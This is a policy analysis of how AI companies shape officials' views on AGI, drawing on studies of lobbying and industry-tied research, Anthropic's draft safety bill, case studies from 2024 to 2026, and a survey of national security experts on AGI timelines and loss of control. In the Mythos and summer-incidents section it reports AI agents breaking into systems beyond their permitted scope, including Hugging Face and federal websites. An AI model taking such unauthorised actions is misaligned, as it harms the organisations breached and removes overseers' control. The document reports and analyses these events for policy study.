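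About half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, and 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict the paper's discussion section, which says that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the research that businesses cited from their own staff, 64% had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

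Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture. This is only partly reassuring, because officials can look up a published article, but when a company describes its own unreleased model, it usually has nothing to cite and officials have to trust it. Such a statement is cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's model. Officials who rely on submissions will therefore tend to get checkable evidence from people who have never used the newest models, and unsupported claims from those who have. They could narrow this gap by asking companies to attach the test results behind each claim.

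The study counts any firm that commented as a business, not just AI developers. The websites that businesses cited may include serious technical reports. The study did not measure whether any agency changed its position, but on that point it cites Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

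### Research with industry ties

Officials also learn about AI from academics, who may have commercial interests in it. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before committing to far-reaching measures. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that the article did not disclose five of the researchers' ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies, including Databricks and Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several contributors had "unlisted affiliations" but didn't name them.

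Anyone could have looked up these jobs, but a congressional aide with an hour to spare would probably have seen a list of university names and looked no further. The ties don't prove that the article was wrong, or that they influenced the other 12 researchers. The article's position was common. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 that year, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The paper doesn't show that he got this idea from industry.

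Casper and colleagues also object that companies hold much of the evidence about AI and choose what to release, which would be a problem even if every contributor had been independent. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. If legislators wait for strong evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, they may never get it. The paper therefore proposes 15 goals for regulation that would first produce evidence.

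A clean record is also poor evidence about something unprecedented. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. AGI cannot have caused harm before it exists, so strictly requiring evidence of past harm would rule out any preparation for it.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that even genuine safety work can help a company resist regulation. They use legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A messaging company can avoid a law by encrypting its users' messages so that it can't read them, which spares it the trouble and cost of handing them over to the police. Safety tests can help a company change the law, because a company that develops the tests becomes the authority on them, and legislators may then accept voluntary testing instead of imposing a legal duty.

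Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in response to SB 1047 that the "nascency" of testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had used the same word in 2023, when it urged government to help such tests mature.

The tests were immature, so the statement was true as well as convenient. Yew and Judge accept that the technologies they discuss may give real protection. They argue from examples and do not measure how often the tactic works. But they do identify a mistake that an official could easily make. An official who watches a company demonstrate a dangerous ability in its own model may conclude that the danger is real and that the company should be the one to measure it, though the demonstration is evidence only that the danger is real.

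### The bill that Anthropic wrote

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed that the draft was its own and said it had been advocating the same proposals since June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, summarise the main terms:

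- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.
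- A federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt the model.
- The law would override some state laws on disclosure and the reporting of incidents.

The word "imminent" matters a great deal. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. Thousands of people might die if someone did, but the company's lawyers could still argue that the risk was not imminent, and the government would have to persuade a judge that it was.

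*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the leaked bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He added that a weak federal law could prevent a stronger one later. The criticism he linked to included a post by Alex Bores, the candidate whom groups linked to Anthropic had backed in Manhattan.

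After the export controls and the Pentagon's supply chain label, Anthropic had its own reasons to want a judge involved. A court would protect the company from an official who acted arbitrarily, which is reasonable to want, but it would also slow down an official who was right.

Gold (2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and Stanciuc reported that the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft.

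Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy would look much like this. A congressional office that wants to regulate AI gets a finished text for free, and the company chooses the starting point. The former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Evaluators who depend on fees from AI companies would also have a reason to be lenient, as would the private certifiers in Ball's plan.

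The cynical reading doesn't explain everything. The bill would subject Anthropic to outside evaluation, and it treats a model that escapes its developer's control as being as dangerous as a biological weapon. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation could have backed Leading the Future instead. Judging by what it asks for, Anthropic appears to want regulation that it could comfortably accept.

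The public knows about this draft only because someone gave it to a journalist. Other companies may have circulated bills that nobody leaked.

### Changed rules and changed beliefs

The evidence that companies have changed rules is stronger than the evidence that they have changed beliefs, though much of it comes from campaigners. Birhane and colleagues quote Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained documents on the EU's AI Act and concluded that technology companies had "secured regulatory carveouts for some of their key AI products". Wei and colleagues interviewed an expert who described attempts to narrow the Act by raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

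A rule change is weak evidence of what the officials who made it believe. A legislator might adopt Anthropic's text because she already feared losing control of AI, or because it was ready and looked like a compromise, even if she didn't think AGI was plausible. A company could also convince an official that AGI is two years away without any rule changing for a decade.

None of these studies asked officials what they thought about AGI before and after they dealt with a company. An experiment like Kalla and Broockman's could. Researchers would ask a few hundred legislative staff when they expect AGI and what it would mean for jobs, AI research and human control. They would then randomly assign the staff to a briefing by a company or one by independent scientists, and ask the same questions again a month later. Any talk about AGI might make it seem closer, so only the difference between the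 two groups would show what the company had added.

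## Four cases in which companies informed officials about advanced AI

Without an experiment, the best way to find out whether companies change officials' minds is to study individual episodes closely. This requires knowing who told an official what, whether the official then spoke or acted differently, and what else could explain the change. Four episodes between 2024 and 2026 are documented well enough to try this. Members of the US House of Representatives and the president of the European Commission heard mostly opinions and forecasts. In Washington in 2026, officials could also look at what AI systems had done.

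### The House in 2024

In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing a House task force on AI, and he told Politico that being scared wasn't enough reason to legislate. He wanted to know what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, thought many of his colleagues had become "much more realistic" and no longer feared "an army of evil robots". He called requiring licences for frontier AI "the wrong path".

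Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that also included Nvidia, some start-ups, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than a threat to humanity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Licensing would have been especially awkward for IBM and Meta because both published the weights of their models. Politico concluded that the campaign had already led key legislators to soften their language.

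That conclusion probably doesn't fit Obernolte. He has a master's degree in AI, and in March 2023 he told the New York Times that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main dangers would not come from evil robots. So IBM was talking to someone who largely agreed with it, as Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts. Obernolte was describing his colleagues' opinions from memory, and nobody had surveyed them.

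Lieu's case is better evidence of a change, because he had stated his earlier view in public. But a year had passed without a catastrophe, which would have calmed many people even without lobbying. Senator Todd Young gave Politico a similar explanation, saying that legislators grew more comfortable as they learned more about the models.

Some of the alarm of 2023 had also come from the industry. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models. An IBM executive at the same hearing asked senators to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Companies may therefore have first raised legislators' alarm and later reduced it.

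By October 2026, Obernolte was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which one critic of Anthropic's leaked draft bill considered much stronger than that draft. He may not have changed his mind about licences, and he has long wanted a federal standard in place of differing state laws. Still, as chair in 2024 he had reported growing doubts about the danger of frontier models. IBM's arguments can't explain why he was sponsoring a law about those models two years later, though AI's progress in the meantime might.

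### "Next year" in Brussels

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in a budget speech in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning "next year". She added that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had expected this around 2050.

Documents the Commission later disclosed show that von der Leyen's forecast was based on statements by three chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. In an open letter, 73 scientists asked her to retract the claim. CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* summarises their argument that the executives' remarks reflected commercial incentives and that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports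 that more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed by mid-November. Shrishak and Birhane are both critics of the industry, and Birhane led the study that counted patterns of capture in news reports.

The Commission's response was sensible, but it defended a weaker claim than the one in von der Leyen's speech. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

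One question the letter raises is whether the forecast came from people with a stake in it, and it clearly did. Huang sells chips for data centres, and Shrishak and Birhane note that the EU wanted to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Amodei and Altman were raising money from investors who hoped for rapid progress. The three disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they all gain if governments expect it to improve quickly. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, the second and third executives added little to what the Commission could learn from the first.

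AI's record in 2026 suggests that von der Leyen's forecast was right. AI systems solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, and found weaknesses in encryption that people had relied on for years. In parts of mathematics, they did more than approach human reasoning. They were still unreliable in other ways, and some of them broke into computer systems without permission. But von der Leyen had forecast only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and by any ordinary reading of that word it did so on time.

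The scientists had good reason to object to the sources, but they were wrong to treat the forecast as baseless. People who build frontier models see the next ones before anyone else, and can be right about them despite their financial interests. An official who had ignored the executives would have had a worse forecast than von der Leyen's. Still, it isn't wise to rely on executives alone. In May 2025 the Commission couldn't tell from their remarks whether they were right this time. Its own scientists at the Joint Research Centre could have compared the forecast with published test results.

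It is less clear whether the executives changed what the Commission did. The Commission's AI Continent plan, published in April 2025, a month before the speech, already described the next generation of models as a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Von der Leyen was also arguing for a budget that could respond quickly to events, and an expected date that had become 24 years earlier was a useful example. She may have quoted the executives because they had persuaded her, or because they suited a speech she would have given anyway.

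Her statement reaches the second of the four levels of understanding, since she thought something close to AGI was plausible within years. She drew a lesson about budgeting from this forecast. She did not use it to discuss whether people could control such systems, or what would happen to workers if companies could copy them.

### Mythos and the summer's incidents

In April 2026, officials in Washington received briefings about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. They reacted quickly by government standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned about the financial system, the agreements on early access to models followed in May, and the order on voluntary reviews came in June.

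Anthropic had its own reasons to impress officials, since it was in a dispute with the Pentagon. But a claim about hacking is easier to check than a forecast about AGI. If a company says its model has found a flaw in a bank's software, the bank's engineers can look at the code. The briefings were therefore closer to the checkable facts in Milgrom and Roberts's theory than to cheap talk. This probably helps explain why Bessent, who had no background in AI, took the matter so seriously.

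Over the summer, AI agents entered computer systems they were not supposed to reach, which gave officials more to worry about. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, says the incidents began in July, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta also disclosed an incident. In late September, OpenAI said that its agents had tried to access an Australian government site and had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies. It then cancelled the release of its latest model.

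Officials learned many of these facts from the companies' own disclosures, so the events are not entirely separate from the companies' words. However, officials have more reason to believe a company that reports its own failure. Companies did not disclose everything voluntarily. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first breach.

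Officials drew opposite conclusions from the incidents. Members of Congress, under pressure from voters who feared losing their jobs, called for stronger oversight. Twenty-three states urged Congress to regulate AI and warned of risks to national security and infrastructure. But President Trump wrote in mid-September that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". This was about two months after the Hugging Face breach, so the earlier incidents had evidently not changed his mind.

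### Lunch at the White House

On 29 September, Trump and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, held a lunch for technology leaders. The guest list had 31 names, including Huang, Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. News reports named executives, investors and politicians among the guests, but no independent scientists.

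Afterwards Trump told reporters, "There's a belief that there should be tremendous self-regulation". He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation automatically. He praised the executives and said of AI, "we can't stifle it". An unnamed chief executive said Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks, according to reports compiled in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said on his way in that the industry must admit the risks it already knew about.

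Trump had held much the same view of self-regulation before his lunch with the executives, so those who wanted light rules had little persuading to do. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that the US "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) adds that Johnson had already called on companies to "self-regulate" and had described fears of AI as a Chinese psychological operation.

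Amodei had the harder job. He had an earlier chance at it over dinner with Trump on the Sunday night, two days before the lunch. Trump still opposed new safety rules when the lunch ended. That is some evidence that a chief executive's warning, even in person, doesn't move an official who has already made up his mind. Amodei may also have got something smaller, such as Trump's agreement to a written text.

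Basu reports that Amodei's company, Anthropic, also warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so it is stronger evidence of what a company believes than a speech is. But the warning isn't conclusive, because lawyers also list many unlikely risks in prospectuses to protect the company.

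### What the executives signed

Accounts of what the executives agreed to differ, partly because journalists wrote at different times that day. Reports from just after the lunch had only Trump's description of a shared belief in self-regulation. He later published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. Nadella and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies were not among the signatories.

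Basu calls the accord a one-page pact, while Mascellino counts two pages, including the one with the signatures. A more important discrepancy is whether the two signed pages belong to Trump's order renaming AI. Stanciuc described them as part of that order, which would mean that six technology companies had endorsed the name "super intelligence", but Mascellino identifies them as the accord. The executives therefore signed safety commitments, and the order was a separate document.

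The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that Trump signed the order that day. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Trump himself seems to have wanted the name. He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers online to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. The episode is poor evidence that companies had convinced him that machines would soon outdo people at nearly everything.

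Kumar (2026) adds in *Trump's AI summit* that Trump proposed a 10-member board to oversee AI safety. The board is not among the accord's four layers of control, so it was apparently Trump's idea and not something the companies had agreed to. The Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, followed in October.

The accord contained no dates, but members of the force set some when they met the six signatories on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement. The table matches them to the accord's four layers.

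| Layer in the September accord | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
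| An independent committee of the board of directors | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are more specific than they were in September, but they remain voluntary. The companies must hire auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the audits themselves, so a company could comply and not receive the findings until 2028. The companies also say only that they "will aim to" have board committees meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post.

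Signatories and the administration's allies also disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility". The text allows both readings, because it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

The summer's incidents probably influenced what the accord covers. Its first layer includes a commitment that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which several of the signatories' models had just done. But OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had reached federal websites can't explain the timing of the lunch, because Johnson had already announced the lunch, about two weeks ahead, when OpenAI made the disclosure. An election was also five weeks away, and a president whose party faced worried voters had good reason to be seen doing something about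 AI.

Trump moved from calling the danger a hoax to publishing a list of controls against some of it, but he did not move towards a law. The companies' failures are a more likely cause of this change than their warnings, though he was hearing about both in the same two weeks.

### Weaknesses in encryption

While Trump was publicly praising self-regulation, companies were talking privately with intelligence officials about encryption. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a secret key. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US, and the Center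 for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The talks had begun in the summer and stayed secret for months. On 2 December, the NSA told organisations to move without delay to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In its own notice, the agency called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments.

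The statements are compatible if the danger is serious but not yet urgent for most people. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once somebody can break the encryption. This would matter to an embassy whose cables must stay secret for decades, but very little to someone paying an electricity bill. Officials who wanted the public to understand the risk could still have explained this in one document.

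Whether the NSA asked the companies to pause their research is still disputed. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, dates the request to some weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. VandeHei also describes a request for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December, however, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

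VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration, not specifically to the NSA, so another part of government may have made it. Or the NSA may not think that limiting research on one topic slows AI. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the request.

Anthropic and OpenAI answered on 5 December in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had "always existed", posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", and they announced no pause.

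The statement is hard for outsiders to assess because it names no affected algorithm. Bitcoin owners, for example, rely on one kind of mathematics to prove that a payment is theirs, and they could not learn from the statement whether it was safe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods either. The secrecy is reasonable, since a full description would help thieves and foreign spies. But it means the public has to trust companies that know much more than it does, as officials usually must when dealing with AI companies.

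As part of the statement, both companies brought forward the switch of their own systems to the new encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. This takes money and engineers' time, so it would be odd to announce if the weaknesses were trivial. The companies also stood to gain from the statement, which advertises the capability of their unreleased models and the companies' responsible behavior.

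The NSA was in a much better position than the public to check the claim the companies brought to it. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for dangerous abilities. The claim also concerned a mathematical weakness, which another mathematician can confirm, and the agency understood the subject at least as well as the companies did.

Officials clearly acted in this case. They warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, and published guidance for organisations. The companies' information is the most likely cause, since the three-agency statement refers to discoveries that American companies had disclosed. But the NSA was also speeding up an existing plan. In 2022, out of concern about quantum computers, it had told operators of national security systems to prepare for post-quantum encryption, and the government published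 the first standards in 2024. The companies therefore only had to persuade officials that encryption needed replacing sooner.

The agency also has two interests of its own, either of which could lead it to request secrecy even if the public were in no danger. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The agency also breaks codes itself, and might prefer that as few people as possible know how to do it.

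The case also raises doubts about how much the administration relies on self-regulation. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, Trump's public statements were a poor guide to what his government was doing about the most advanced models.

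### Words and events

Officials seem to respond more to what AI has done than to what executives predict. The clearest government action followed the reports on Mythos and on encryption, where specialists could examine a specific ability. Forecasts and general arguments mostly changed what officials said. Von der Leyen repeated the executives' timeline in a speech, and Lieu asked for a more precise account of the threat.

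Visible events alone were not enough, however. Two months of incidents did not stop Trump from calling the danger a hoax, and the accord he eventually published took the form he had favoured all along. The others had existing leanings too. Obernolte already doubted that robots would rise up, von der Leyen already wanted a flexible budget, and the NSA already wanted new encryption. In each case, information from companies helped officials do more of what they were already inclined to do, or do it sooner. It is hard to find an official in these episodes whose view a company reversed. Lieu comes closest, but nobody can show that a company was responsible.

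Institutions probably matter as much as the type of evidence. When companies found weaknesses in encryption, they could report them to an agency with thousands of experts and a duty to protect codes. The Treasury could treat Mythos as a threat to banks. No department has a similar responsibility for AGI as a whole, so a company that believed it was a year from building AGI would have no obvious office to tell.

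Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these are not a random sample. They became public because Politico interviewed legislators, campaigners obtained documents, and sources talked to reporters.

The events that prompted officials to respond were also all about computer security. An official can respond well to a model that finds flaws in software without having thought about what happens when its owner runs 100,000 copies of it. AGI could affect employment and the distribution of power just as much, but no event like the Hugging Face breach has drawn officials' attention to either.

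## Surveys of officials about AGI and its risks

Case studies can show what Obernolte or Bessent thought, but it takes a survey to show how many of their colleagues agreed. Pollsters also usually promise anonymity, so officials can admit to doubts or ignorance that would embarrass them in a hearing. Several polls of officials since 2022 have covered AI, mostly regulation and officials' own use of chatbots. One survey from 2026 covered AGI at length.

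### Who answered the national security survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 specialists in US national security for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in or for Congress.

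The team sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked respondents to suggest other people. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and respondents could claim $150 for answering it. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible.

The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying the survey opened right after the news about Mythos and closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The answers therefore predate most of the summer's incidents.

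Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains". This is stricter than matching skilled people across most intellectual work, so respondents would presumably expect AGI in the looser sense a little sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that AI researchers have given substantially different answers in such surveys when questions were framed differently.

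### When they expect AGI

Each respondent gave the dates by which they thought AGI-like systems had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, with the 50% date as their best guess. The median best guess was 2032. About 63% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and 80% by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people said AGI would never lead to it.

Nineteen respondents gave their three dates in an impossible order, for example with the 10% date after the 50% date. The researchers corrected two obvious reversals and kept only the best guess from the other 17, so the headline dates don't depend on the inconsistent answers.

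These officials and experts expect AGI much sooner than AI researchers did a few years ago. In a 2023 survey that the forecasting review describes, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, down from 2060 a year earlier. The national security group's date is 15 years earlier than the 2023 figure, but the group answered three years later, after AI had improved a great deal. Tkeshelashvili said many of them had revised their predictions within the previous few months.

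Most of this group therefore thinks AGI is plausible within years, which is the second level of understanding. A minority rejected the question. One respondent wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment.

Few respondents wanted the government to make AGI a priority, although most expected it within a decade. Asked which of four kinds of AI system to develop first, only 10% chose the one that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is the closest to AGI.

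### The chance of losing control

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, misstated this result. It reported that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. If five respondents answered 10%, 15%, 33%, 75% and 90%, the median would be 33%, but two of the five, or 40%, would think loss of control more likely than not.

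In the real data, about a quarter of respondents answered 75% or more, and about half answered 33% or less, so the share who thought loss of control more likely than not was between a quarter and a half. The press release's 33% falls inside that range only by coincidence. Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch event, calling respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, which a median answer of 33% doesn't support.

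Different definitions of loss of control may partly explain the spread of answers. The full report describes it as AI operating outside human control, while the press release adds that people would have no way to regain control.

The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had something milder than a takeover in mind. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who gives loss of control a 33% chance and catastrophe a 3% chance must expect people to survive most losses of control, and perhaps to reverse them. Stix and colleagues would call these cases deviation or bounded loss of control.

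Respondents split evenly on whether reliable signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. A smaller group of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None of them was highly confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

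### Comparing risk with tolerance

The survey's most quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. The researchers derived this figure from two questions, in which respondents chose a range for how likely a catastrophe was by 2050 and a range for how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI.

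Suppose a retired general puts the chance of catastrophe at "1% to under 5%" and says society should accept "below 1%". Her estimate is in a higher range than her limit, so she counts as above it. If she had chosen "1% to under 5%" for both, she would count as at her limit. But because the ranges are wide, she might privately have thought the risk was 1.5% and the limit 4.5%, well above the risk, and still be part of the 61%. The researchers would have left her out if she had said she was too uncertain to set a limit, as 24% of respondents did.

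Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Their answers break down as follows:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 45% | 25 |
| Same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% therefore represents 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. A heading over one of the report's charts makes the stronger claim that most experts place the risk above their own limit, but the chart shows that only 45% do.

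The two questions also differ in scope. The first covers an AI catastrophe from any source, including a Chinese laboratory or a terrorist group. The second covers the risk officials would accept in pursuing American leadership. An official might put the total risk at 10%, accept only 1%, and still want the US to race ahead because he thinks the danger comes mainly from other countries. The researchers would count his estimate as above his limit.

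Respondents' views on policy were fairly moderate. On the balance between speed and safety, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% wanted to strongly prioritise safety, and only 2% wanted to strongly prioritise speed.

### What they wrote about relying on industry

The researchers also asked respondents to describe, in their own words, the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Many named a shortage of technical skill inside government and linked it to dependence on companies. One described "dependence on industry voices, no independent capacity for evaluation". Another thought the policy community was "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". A third said the knowledge gap lets companies shape policy to favour "profit over the public interest".

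These comments are useful because most of the respondents had worked in government, unlike most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Respondents also brought up the companies unprompted, since the question asked about gaps in general.

The report gives no count, so the comments don't show how common the concern is. The researchers used language models to help find themes in the answers, then read the full text themselves. People who complain about a lack of expertise in government may be thinking of their colleagues rather than themselves, and some of them could benefit if government hired more experts.

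Respondents didn't simply believe what companies told them. One wrote that companies claim everything is possible, while "their models fail drastically in NatSec settings today". But an official who has learned from such failures to discount the industry's claims might also discount an accurate warning about next year's model.

Dependence on industry also didn't make respondents want less contact with it. In a separate question, 38% named coordination between government and companies as one of the main gaps in defending against AI threats. Some preferred closer information sharing to a "Manhattan Project" that would leave the country relying on a few firms. They seem to want to keep talking to the companies while being able to check what they hear.

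Roughly three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluating models as effective at reducing catastrophic risk, a larger share than for any other measure. In their written answers, many said the government couldn't do this testing on its own. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that inability as a key finding, but the survey shows only that respondents believe it. The NSA's work on encryption suggests that at least one agency can check some claims very well.

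### Who was missing

More than 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their current role. They are probably much better informed about AI than the typical colonel or diplomat. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue.

In the report's foreword, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, describe the sample size as a guard against bias in either direction. A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for bias in who gets invited or who replies, such as the bias that comes from recruiting within the same networks.

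Non-response could make a large difference. The 111 completed surveys amount to about 32% of the 350 invitations. Suppose that only 40% of the people who didn't reply expect AGI by 2035, compared with 80% of those who did. Then the figure for everyone invited would be

0.32 × 80% + 0.68 × 40% ≈ 53%.

The 40% is invented, and those who declined may have been busy rather than sceptical. But respondents could strongly agree even if the people the institute tried to reach were evenly split.

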